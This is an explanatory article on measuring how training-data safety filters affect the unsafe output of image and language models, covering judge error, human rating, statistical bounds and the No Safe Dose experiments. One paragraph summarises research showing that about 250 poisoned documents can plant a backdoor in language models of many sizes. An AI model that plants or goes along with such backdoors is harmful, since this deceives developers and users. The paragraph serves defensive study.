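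For a filtered model the correction can be very imprecise, because $f$ may be larger than the rate the tester wants to measure. If people label 1,000 samples as safe and the judge flags ten of them, $f$ is about 1%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. In the made-up case, an error of half a point in $f$ would move the filtered model's corrected rate from 0.5% to 1.1%, or to slightly below zero. It may be more useful for people to check every flagged sample, which removes the false positives directly but doesn't reveal the unsafe samples the judge missed.

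Image judges vary widely in accuracy. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images and found agreement rates of 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%. These figures are not enough for the correction, because overall agreement doesn't separate missed unsafe images from false alarms.

### When the judge resembles the filter

The formula assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting unsafe samples from both models. That is unlikely if the judge and the filter are the same classifier, or if their developers trained them on the same examples or used the same definition of the unwanted content. The unsafe examples that the filter misses then stay in the training data, the filtered model learns to imitate them, and the judge misses the imitations.

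Suppose that 3% of the unfiltered model's images are unsafe photographs and 1% are unsafe drawings, and that the filter recognises only the photographs. In the filtered model's output, unsafe photographs fall to 0.3% of images while unsafe drawings stay at 1%. The true unsafe rate therefore falls from 4% to 1.3%, about a third of what it was. A judge that also misses unsafe drawings would measure a tenfold fall, from 3% to 0.3%.

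The DeepMind researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and as their main automatic method for scoring the models' outputs. They chose it as the filter because it most closely matched what the automatic evaluation measured. For a different mitigation that screened the model's outputs, they used a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both screen the outputs and score them. They also had people rate about 300 continuations from each model, which makes it possible to check Perspective's scores against human ratings.

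The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The separate classifier's correlation fell much less, from 0.59 to 0.54. This fits the idea that a classifier scores samples less accurately when it was also used to filter the training data, but the evidence is mixed, because the separate classifier's correlation dropped to 0.46 with the mildest filter.

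Human ratings confirmed that toxicity fell, and across all the methods in the study, models with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human scores too. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied. One that scored 0.90 described a Belgian-style ale. The gap between Perspective and human ratings of these samples grew as the researchers applied stronger mitigations. After the strongest ones, some of which combined filtered training data with output screening, most of the samples that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

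Some of this follows from the judge-error formula, even without a shared blind spot. In the made-up case with a sensitivity of 0.8, false positives make up 23% of the flagged samples from the unfiltered model and 71% of those from the filtered one, only because genuine cases have become rarer. But Perspective's mistakes were also systematic. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations by hand and considered 34% toxic, 32% false positives and the rest unclear. Below a certain point, a further drop in such a judge's score may mean only that the model mentions certain groups of people less often.

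Using a judge from another developer, trained on other data, reduces the risk of a shared blind spot. Using several such judges reduces it further, and Friedrich and colleagues used four in their image study. Giving a language model new instructions may not be enough to make it an independent judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they already applied.

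### Judges that err more on one model's outputs

A judge can also favour one model for reasons unrelated to the filter. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). That judge was barely better than guessing at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and did clearly better with Qwen's.

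Correcting the grades with the same pair of error rates for both models made the comparison less accurate, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used human labels from each model separately correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. In mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, the raw grades still put Gemma about four points behind.

Gemma and Qwen come from different companies. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart are much more alike, so the judge's error rates should differ less between them. The rates may still not be equal, because filtering is supposed to change what a model produces. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of outputs raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which drew on 6,642 human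 labels, found that judges validated on one model's outputs were less accurate on another's. Its labels covered only outputs that a judge had already flagged, so its estimate that judges do little better than chance is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use.

Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting the gap between them with a confidence interval. For a matched pair, people therefore have to label samples from both the filtered and the unfiltered model. If the gap is large, the tester should make a weaker claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most convenient result.

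### Blind human rating

Human raters should not know which model produced a sample, since someone who expects the filter to work may judge unclear cases in the filtered model's favor. The tester can remove all labels and shuffle the samples from both models together, as the DeepMind team did before sending its samples out for rating. Blinding may fail if one model's pictures are visibly worse, so the tester may want to ask the raters afterwards to guess which model made each sample.

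People also disagree about what is unsafe. In *DiSCO* (2026), a study of image safety, three people labelled 562 generated images. At least one of them marked 52 images as uncertain, and all three agreed on 81.0% of the rest. Agreement about toxic text was lower in the DeepMind study, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its raters did not know how to treat satire, neutral reports of war or crime, or passages that quoted an insult in order to object to it. A tester who writes down how to label such cases before the rating starts will get more consistent labels and will be less able to decide them later in favour of the filter.

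Random selection gives raters few unsafe samples from a well-filtered model. The DeepMind researchers therefore picked extra continuations with high automatic scores and gave each of them less weight in the average, to make up for choosing them more often. They also limited high-scoring continuations to at most 30% of those that raters saw. Even so, 30.2% of the raters reported at some point that the work harmed their well-being much more than similar tasks without toxic text.

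### When no sample is unsafe

Sometimes the judge flags nothing at all from the filtered model. If the true unsafe rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no unsafe sample among $n$ independent ones is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves this chance at 5% or more is a 95% upper bound on $q$:

$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 1,000 samples is unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe rate is 0.3%, as it was for the images that the GLIDE team checked by eye. Content that appears in 0.1% of samples has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws.

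Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a drug trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. When testing a model, thoroughness depends on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 80% of unsafe samples and flags none in 1,000, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to almost 0.4%. If the judge can't recognise the content at all, flagging none is no evidence that the content is rare.

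The bound applies only to prompts like those the tester sampled, and each group of prompts needs a separate bound. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts are direct requests and none of those 50 produces an unsafe response, the unsafe rate on direct requests could still be about 6%. Drawing 1,000 samples from a single prompt gives a bound only for that prompt.

OpenAI ran a much larger test after removing near-duplicates from its training set. It generated images for 50,000 of the set's captions and found no copies of training images. If the captions were chosen at random and the search missed no copies, the upper bound on the copying rate is 0.006%, or six copies per 100,000 images. This is a strong result for captions from the training set, but it gives no bound for other kinds of prompts.

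A count of zero for the filtered model also may not establish an effect if the unfiltered model's count is nearly as low. If the unfiltered model produces three unsafe samples on the same 1,000 prompts and the filtered model produces none, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. If the unfiltered model produces five instead, the p-value is 0.03.

### Hand-picked pictures

Developers like to show the effect of a filter with two pictures side by side, an unsafe one from the unfiltered model and a harmless one from the filtered model. Such a pair helps readers understand what kind of content the developer means, but it is very weak evidence that the models differ, because whoever chose the pictures could probably have found a similar pair even if they didn't. If both models produce an unsafe picture 20% of the time for some prompt, someone who draws ten pictures from each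 has an 89% chance of getting at least one unsafe picture from the unfiltered model, and is almost certain to get a harmless one from the filtered model. The same twenty pictures would usually also include a pair that makes the filter look harmful.

Choosing the prompt after seeing the results has the same effect, since among hundreds of prompts a few will show a striking contrast by luck. A developer who wants to show pictures can avoid both problems by fixing the prompts and seeds in advance and printing the first few samples from each model, whatever they contain. OpenAI described its observations about gender in samples from its two GLIDE models as anecdotal, then counted words in the captions of the filtered and unfiltered datasets. Those counts measured how the filter had changed the data, but measuring the models would have required counting the people in their pictures.

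## Image models trained on known shares of unsafe images

OpenAI's 2022 check compared one filtered model with one unfiltered model, and OpenAI published almost no numbers from it. For *No Safe Dose*, Felix Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model many times on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, then counted the unsafe images each version produced. Friedrich, the first author, works at both TU Darmstadt, a German university, and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models and provided computing power for the study. An image model developer has an interest in how much of the blame falls on training data, but the team offers its models, images and labels to other researchers, who can check the results.

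### One model, seven datasets

The image model, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters and, like GLIDE, turns noise into a picture step by step. Its ready-made text encoder, T5-Gemma, stays fixed during training. The team gathered 7.94 million captioned pictures from three public collections. The pictures were made with image generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a classifier that covers nine categories of harm, flagged about 96,000 of the pictures (1.21%) as unsafe.

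For the 0% dataset, the team removed the flagged pictures without replacing them. For the 5% and 9.6% datasets, it added extra copies of the flagged pictures to the full collection. The smaller datasets are random subsets, except that one includes all 96,000 flagged pictures.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with copies | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
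| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Every run used the same hyperparameters and seed and lasted 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, or 25.6 million pictures, so the 0% model repeated its pictures very slightly more often than the 1.21% model. The comparison between these two models matters most to a developer because 1.21% was the collection's original share of unsafe images. The runs needed little enough compute to be repeated, with the first 21 averaging about 120 GPU-hours each.

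The team drew 10,000 samples from each model, using 1,000 safe prompts and 1,000 unsafe prompts for each category of harm. LlavaGuard was both the filter and the main classifier used to score the samples, which can make filtering look more effective than it is, so the team also scored the same samples with three other classifiers. The share of samples rated unsafe was lower for the filtered model with all four classifiers, falling from 20.6% to 16.6% with LlavaGuard, from 22.9% to 19.3% with ShieldGemma, from 12.0% to 9.2% with the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and from 11.0% to 9.2% with LlamaGuard-3. These rates differ by about a factor of two between classifiers, but the relative reduction is fairly consistent, at 16% to 23%.

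### How large the effect is

On the 9,000 unsafe prompts, LlavaGuard flagged 2,053 samples from the unfiltered model (22.8%) and 1,644 from the filtered one (18.3%), a difference of 4.5 percentage points. If the two sets of samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.60 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 to 5.7 points. Both models received the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval.

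On the 1,000 safe prompts, the judge flagged 9 samples from the unfiltered model and 12 from the filtered one. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the effect is "exclusively adversarial", but these counts can't support that claim. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points in favour of the unfiltered model to 0.6 points in favour of the filtered one. That is compatible with no effect on safe prompts, but also with filtering cutting the rate by a fifth, as it did on unsafe ones. A cut of that size would be a difference of about 0.2 points, and a tester would need about 35,000 safe prompts per model for a good chance of detecting it.

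The team estimates that filtering lowers the unsafe rate on unsafe prompts by about 10 points, or 35%. But that estimate compares the 0% model with the 5% model, whose dataset had four times the original share of unsafe images. A developer who starts from the original dataset gets a smaller reduction of about 20%.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues describe a "17-fold amplification" because 1.2% unsafe training pictures led to 20.6% unsafe samples. But 16.6% of samples were unsafe even without the flagged pictures, so those pictures added about 4.1 points, which is 3.4 times their share of the data. When they made up 9.6% of the data, they added 9.8 points, a ratio close to one. These ratios also depend on the test, in which nine out of ten prompts are requests for something unsafe. On safe prompts alone, the share of unsafe samples was about the same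 as the share of unsafe training pictures.

To see how much the result depends on chance in training, the team trained three of the models again with a second seed and tested both sets of models on 4,000 of the prompts. By the end of training, the seeds were within 0.4 points of each other:

| Unsafe share | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 1.21% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
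| 9.6% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

The team also ran a larger check, with less reassuring results. They trained five models on each of the 0% and 1.21% datasets and sampled from each model with five seeds. Rates ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% for the unfiltered models and from 11.4% to 20.1% for the filtered ones. Every filtered rate was below every unfiltered rate, which is evidence that filtering lowers the rate. But with only five models per dataset, the 95% interval for the size of the reduction runs from under 2 percentage points to over 6.

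The published grid for this check also seems to contain a copying error. Its first row gives one trained model under five sampling seeds, and its first column gives five trained models under one sampling seed. The row and column should share only one number, but they are identical for both datasets. One filtered model's rate also moved from 13.6% to 19.9% when only the sampling seed changed, far more than chance would normally produce with 10,000 samples. The grid is therefore poor evidence of how much the filtered models vary.

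Testing partly trained models to save money can miss a filter's effect. In the repeated runs, the filtered and unfiltered models had almost the same unsafe rate a quarter of the way through training, 33.5% and 33.7% with the first seed and 28.8% and 28.7% with the second. The gap opened later, while both rates were falling.

Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. FID, a standard measure of how much a model's pictures as a group differ from real ones, was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one (lower is better). This is unsurprising, since the filter removes only about one picture in eighty.

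### Which categories responded

The next table gives the unsafe rate by category, as a percentage of all 10,000 samples, for six of the nine categories.

| Category | Share of flagged training images | 0% model | 1.21% model | 9.6% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 |
| Weapons, substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
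| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Nudity fell by 40% and violence by only 9% between the model trained on 1.21% unsafe images and the model trained on none. Nudity accounted for 1.8 points of the 4.1-point drop. Weapons and substance abuse made up the largest part of the flagged images but only 0.8 points of the drop, so the number of images a filter removes from a category is a poor predictor of how much removing them will change the model.

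Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn from examples what a naked body looks like, whereas hate and self-harm depend more on how a viewer interprets the scene. That may be right for hate. A simpler explanation for self-harm is that the filter had very little to remove, since only about 200 of the 96,000 flagged pictures belonged to that category. To make the 5% dataset, the team added equal numbers of pictures from every category, which raised the share of the rare ones. The model trained on it produced 82 self-harm samples in 10,000, compared with 23 for the 0% model. The amount of self-harm a model produces therefore seems to depend on its training data when there are enough examples.

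### Proportion, count and exposure

The share of unsafe pictures in a dataset predicts a model's rate of unsafe samples much better than the number of unsafe pictures does. Share and number usually rise together, but two comparisons among the seven datasets separate them. With 96,000 unsafe pictures in each dataset, the model produced 20.6% unsafe samples when the dataset held 7.94 million pictures and 26.2% when it held 1 million. With a 1.21% share in each, the rates were 20.6% for the larger dataset and 21.5% for the smaller one, a difference within the range of chance (p = 0.145), although the larger dataset held eight times as many unsafe pictures.

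In very small datasets, the same share of unsafe pictures can lead to a higher rate of unsafe output. The model trained on 100,000 pictures, 1,200 of them unsafe, had a rate of 23.5%, clearly higher than models trained on larger datasets with the same share. Training went through that dataset 256 times, and the team suspects that the lack of variety harmed the model more generally.

Friedrich and colleagues also restrict their claim to a fixed training budget, because the result could equally be due to the total number of times the model was shown unsafe pictures. Every run used 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, so a larger unsafe share also meant more showings of unsafe pictures. In the million-picture dataset with a 9.6% share, each unsafe picture came up about 26 times, compared with about three times in the full collection. That makes roughly 2.5 million showings of unsafe pictures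 over the whole run, compared with 310,000 for the full collection.

One more run helps separate the effect of the unsafe share from that of total exposure. The team trained a model on data with a 0.6% unsafe share for 200,000 steps instead of 100,000. By the end, it had been trained on unsafe images about as many times as the model with a 1.21% share in its normal run. If total exposure mattered, the unsafe rate should have risen during the second half of training. It stayed close to 18.4%, while the 1.21% model had reached 20.0% with the same exposure. This is only weak evidence that the share matters more, because the run had a single seed, the standard error of each rate is about 0.6 points, and longer training may lower the rate for other reasons, hiding an effect of exposure.

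In language models, some effects depend on the number of examples rather than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments with backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. About 250 planted documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. For the largest, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Perhaps the results differ from those for image models because clean text contains no ordinary uses of a backdoor's trigger, while many harmless captions overlap with requests for violent pictures. Developers shouldn't assume that a tiny share of other unwanted material is harmless because a small share of unsafe images had a small effect.

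### The floor

The filtered model's 16.6% is the floor, the unsafe rate that remains when the filter finds no unsafe example left in the training data. It is about four times the size of the filter's effect. The team trained further models to find out where it comes from:

| Filter that passed every training image | Training images | Text encoder | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
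| LlavaGuard | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| All four classifiers | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| All four classifiers | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| LlavaGuard, real photographs | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

Part of the floor may be judge error, since automatic classifiers produced all the scores. The 1% rate on safe prompts suggests few false alarms on ordinary scenes, but the classifiers may well make more mistakes on borderline pictures. The floor comes mainly from prompts that fail only some of the time. When the team drew 16 samples for each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and 2% did every time.

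The filter may also have missed unsafe pictures. Of the 7.85 million that LlavaGuard passed, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the floor. But in their own results, a flagged share of 1.21% added about four points, so missed pictures could plausibly account for three or four points, though not for 16.6.

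The stricter filter gives about the same result. When the team kept only pictures that all four classifiers passed, it discarded another 14.7% of the data and the floor fell by three percentage points, to 13.6%. With 769,000 pictures in each dataset, the stricter filter lowered the floor by 1.5 percentage points. Each figure comes from one training run, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

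The four classifiers could all miss the same things, but they probably don't. On a subset of the training pictures, Friedrich and colleagues found that LlavaGuard's agreement with each of the others was only 0.24 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. And because LlavaGuard did both the filtering and the judging, a kind of picture that it never recognises could not have contributed to the 16.6%. It may, however, have passed many borderline pictures, and the model may have learned from them to draw worse ones.

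The floor also appeared when a model was trained on real photographs instead of generated pictures, and it was higher, at 23.1%. The team trained no unfiltered model on photographs, so this does not show that filtering works less well on them. The photographs' captions also came from a different source, which could have affected how well the model followed the prompts.

In the May version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder, T5-Gemma. It had learned from web-scale data that the team's filter did not cover, so it might convey unsafe ideas to an image model that had never trained on an unsafe picture. As evidence, they reported that replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the floor from 16.6% to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gives 14.7%, so the safety training accounts for 5.1 points of the drop and the switch to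 CLIP for the rest.

That reduction is useful, but it is weak evidence about the cause. An encoder that garbles requests for unsafe images will lower the unsafe rate regardless of where the model's ability to draw them comes from. The filter also had a similar effect with every encoder, between 3.4 and 4.1 points.

For the November version, the team tested the encoder more directly. They calculated the average difference between T5-Gemma's outputs for 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, then removed that component from the encoded captions during sampling. The unsafe rate was 16.8% with the component removed and 15.6% with it left in, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random component gave 15.4%. This rules out one simple way the encoder could be responsible. The encoder could still convey different harms in different ways, which a single average over nine categories would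 not capture.

The team now favours a third explanation, that the image model composes unsafe pictures from harmless parts. A model trained on pictures of kitchen knives, people arguing and spilled red paint may be able to draw a stabbing. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) describes the same problem in image generators that follow detailed instructions well.

Experiments with simple shapes show that image models can combine parts in this way. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained models on images of circles and triangles in two colours and two sizes, leaving out some of the eight combinations. The models learned to draw the missing ones. The ability appeared suddenly during training because an image is correct only if all three attributes are. For example, a model that gets each attribute right half the time draws the full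 combination correctly about 12% of the time, while one that gets each right 95% of the time does so 86% of the time.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found limits to this ability. They trained models from scratch on four shapes in eight colours. When the training data covered three quarters of the combinations, the models drew all the others correctly. Training on more combinations helped, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not. The models did worse on other pairs of skills. When asked for an unseen pairing of shape and number, they drew the right shape only 10% of the time, even at the highest coverage. They also did poorly outside the range of their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, every model could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, but none could draw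 one with a radius of 27.

If large image models behave similarly, a filter should work best on content that harmless pictures don't contain in any form, and worst on content that is an unusual arrangement of common things. The categories roughly fit this. Filtering the data reduced nudity the most and violence much less. But prompts for nudity produced more of the remaining unsafe samples than prompts for any other category. Perhaps pictures of swimwear and bare shoulders are similar enough to nudity to help the model generate it.

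*No Safe Dose* provides only indirect evidence for composition. Friedrich and colleagues infer it mainly because they find the other explanations insufficient, and nobody has shown that the parts of a particular unsafe sample came from particular harmless pictures. Tripling the size of the image model barely changed the floor, from 16.6% to 16.3%, although a larger network might be expected to combine parts better. A more direct test would also remove some of the harmless parts, as filters against a whole concept do. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), for example, examines filters meant to remove all pictures of children.

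### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune an image model before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues did this with all seven models, using about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had passed as safe. Every model became less safe, and the 0% model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points:

| Unsafe share in the original training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
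|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.21% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The team emphasises that the order of the models stayed the same and that the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models shrank only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The gap that matters to a developer, between the 0% and 1.21% models, shrank proportionally more, from about 4 points to 1.3. The 95% interval for the 1.3-point gap runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.5, without allowing for differences between training runs. Most of the filter's benefit was therefore lost after fine-tuning, even though none of the classifiers flagged any of the fine-tuning data as unsafe.

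Friedrich and his co-authors think that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, including those of unsafe scenes. Damaged pictures could also explain the increases. The fine-tuning went through its small dataset about 1,600 times, and when the team used the same schedule on the SafeCLIP model, the pictures broke down into artifacts that the judge mistook for unsafe content. A run one twentieth as long avoided this and gave nearly the same increases, 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with SafeCLIP, so damaged pictures are probably not the main cause.

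## Side effects that the comparison brings to light

In 2022, OpenAI compared two GLIDE models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and also found an unexpected side effect of the filtering. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. Without the unfiltered model, OpenAI could easily have blamed the whole imbalance on pictures of executives on the internet.

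### Why the filter removed more women

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original collection might show women in sexualised settings more often than men, even if it contains about as many pictures of each. A filter that worked exactly as intended would then remove more pictures of women. The filter might also be biased, because of how OpenAI built it or defined the category, and flag harmless pictures of women more often than similar pictures of men. A more accurate filter would help with the second problem but not the first.

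The filters processed only images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. Counting took a few minutes, so a developer can run this check before training any model.

The counts confirm the direction of the change, but the difference between them is too small to explain the result for "a ceo". Suppose a fifth of the chief executives in the original pictures were women. Removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would lower the women's share only from 20% to 18.6%. To lower it to 2%, the filter would have had to remove more than nine tenths of the women. Perhaps it removed a much larger share of the women from pictures of executives than from the rest of the collection, or perhaps the model amplified a small change in its data. Chance could also have contributed, since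 OpenAI described only one model of each kind and did not say how many pictures it had looked at.

### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI responded by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It was only trying to keep the filter from making the original data's biases worse, not to remove them.

OpenAI explained the method with the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, then out of every 100 pictures, 25 cats and 12.5 dogs remain, and dogs make up a third of the new dataset. Multiplying the training error on every dog picture by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as using each one twice.

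Real pictures don't come sorted like this, so OpenAI trained a classifier to work out the weights. It drew pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets in equal proportions and trained the classifier to predict which dataset each picture came from. The weight of a picture $x$ is then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weight estimates how many times more common such pictures are in the unfiltered dataset than in the filtered one. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered dataset and a third of the filtered one, so their weight is 1.5. Cats make up half and two thirds, so theirs is 0.75. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat, as in the simpler calculation.

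The classifier must not be too good at its task. A very powerful one might learn the filter's own rule and identify exactly which pictures the filter had kept. Because every kept picture appears once in each dataset, the classifier would then give remaining dogs and remaining cats the same weight, 0.375, and dogs would still make up only a third of the training. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of another network's outputs, on top of a small CLIP model. This was enough to recognise broad categories that the filter had thinned out, but not to predict whether the filter would keep a particular picture.

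After OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with the new weights, the outputs became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where it had noticed bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. The post swaps its earlier figures here, giving 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman", so it is unclear which word ended up higher. OpenAI published no count of the men and women in the reweighted model's images.

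Reweighting can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. It may also partly undo the filter, because the remaining pictures that most resemble the removed ones tend to get the highest weights. For example, a picture that only just passed as non-sexual could count four times in training. A developer who reweights should therefore test again for unwanted content, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention a repeat test.

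OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3 to gain training data and to reduce the model's bias against drawing women, who appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filters removed. OpenAI gave no figures for this reduction when it explained the change. When a prompt left the details open, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, a bias that OpenAI likened to DALL·E 2's. The same family of models can therefore draw too few women for one prompt and too many for another, so a tester needs a range of prompts to measure this kind of bias.

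### Toxicity filters and the recognition of toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of a language model's training data can make the model worse at recognising such text, which matters if the developer wants to use it to moderate a forum. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, based on early experiments with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained models on the web collection C4 and on versions of it that excluded documents with Perspective toxicity scores above a given threshold, then fine-tuned each model on several tasks. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it.

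Their scores also fell on question-answering tests that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed | Data kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

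Differences of a point or so between single models may be due to chance, but the scores fall at every step as the filter gets stricter. Longpre and colleagues note that the shrinking dataset could be the reason, but two of their other results suggest it is not the only one. Removing the least toxic 8% of the data raised the average score and produced the model that was best at identifying toxicity on every test set. A text-quality filter that removed 27% of the data raised question-answering scores by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered them by 2.0%.

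Toxic documents may contain a lot of useful text. In C4, they were 2.5 times as long as the average document. In the Pile, another training dataset, books had more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also scored high for quality. When Longpre and colleagues left the books out of the training data, the model's toxic output fell by 6.2% and its ability to identify toxicity fell by 1.3%.

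Developers rarely release a language model straight after pre-training, so the more practical question is which pre-training data gives the least toxic model once they have trained or instructed it to behave well. To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of models with a billion parameters each. Every dataset contained the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, plus enough posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive discussion, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

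One of these was steering, in which Li and colleagues looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifted the activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity on prompts from the Toxigen collection, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. It also gives the error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises if a method damages the model.

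| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic to begin with and less toxic after every one of these methods. Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

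$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Steering along a highly entangled direction also disturbs other concepts. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. A model trained on very little toxic text might therefore have a representation of toxicity that is hard to separate from other concepts.

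The evidence for this in the larger models is modest. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were only about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained without them. Li and colleagues put more emphasis on the increase in the number of highly accurate components, because steering acts on those.

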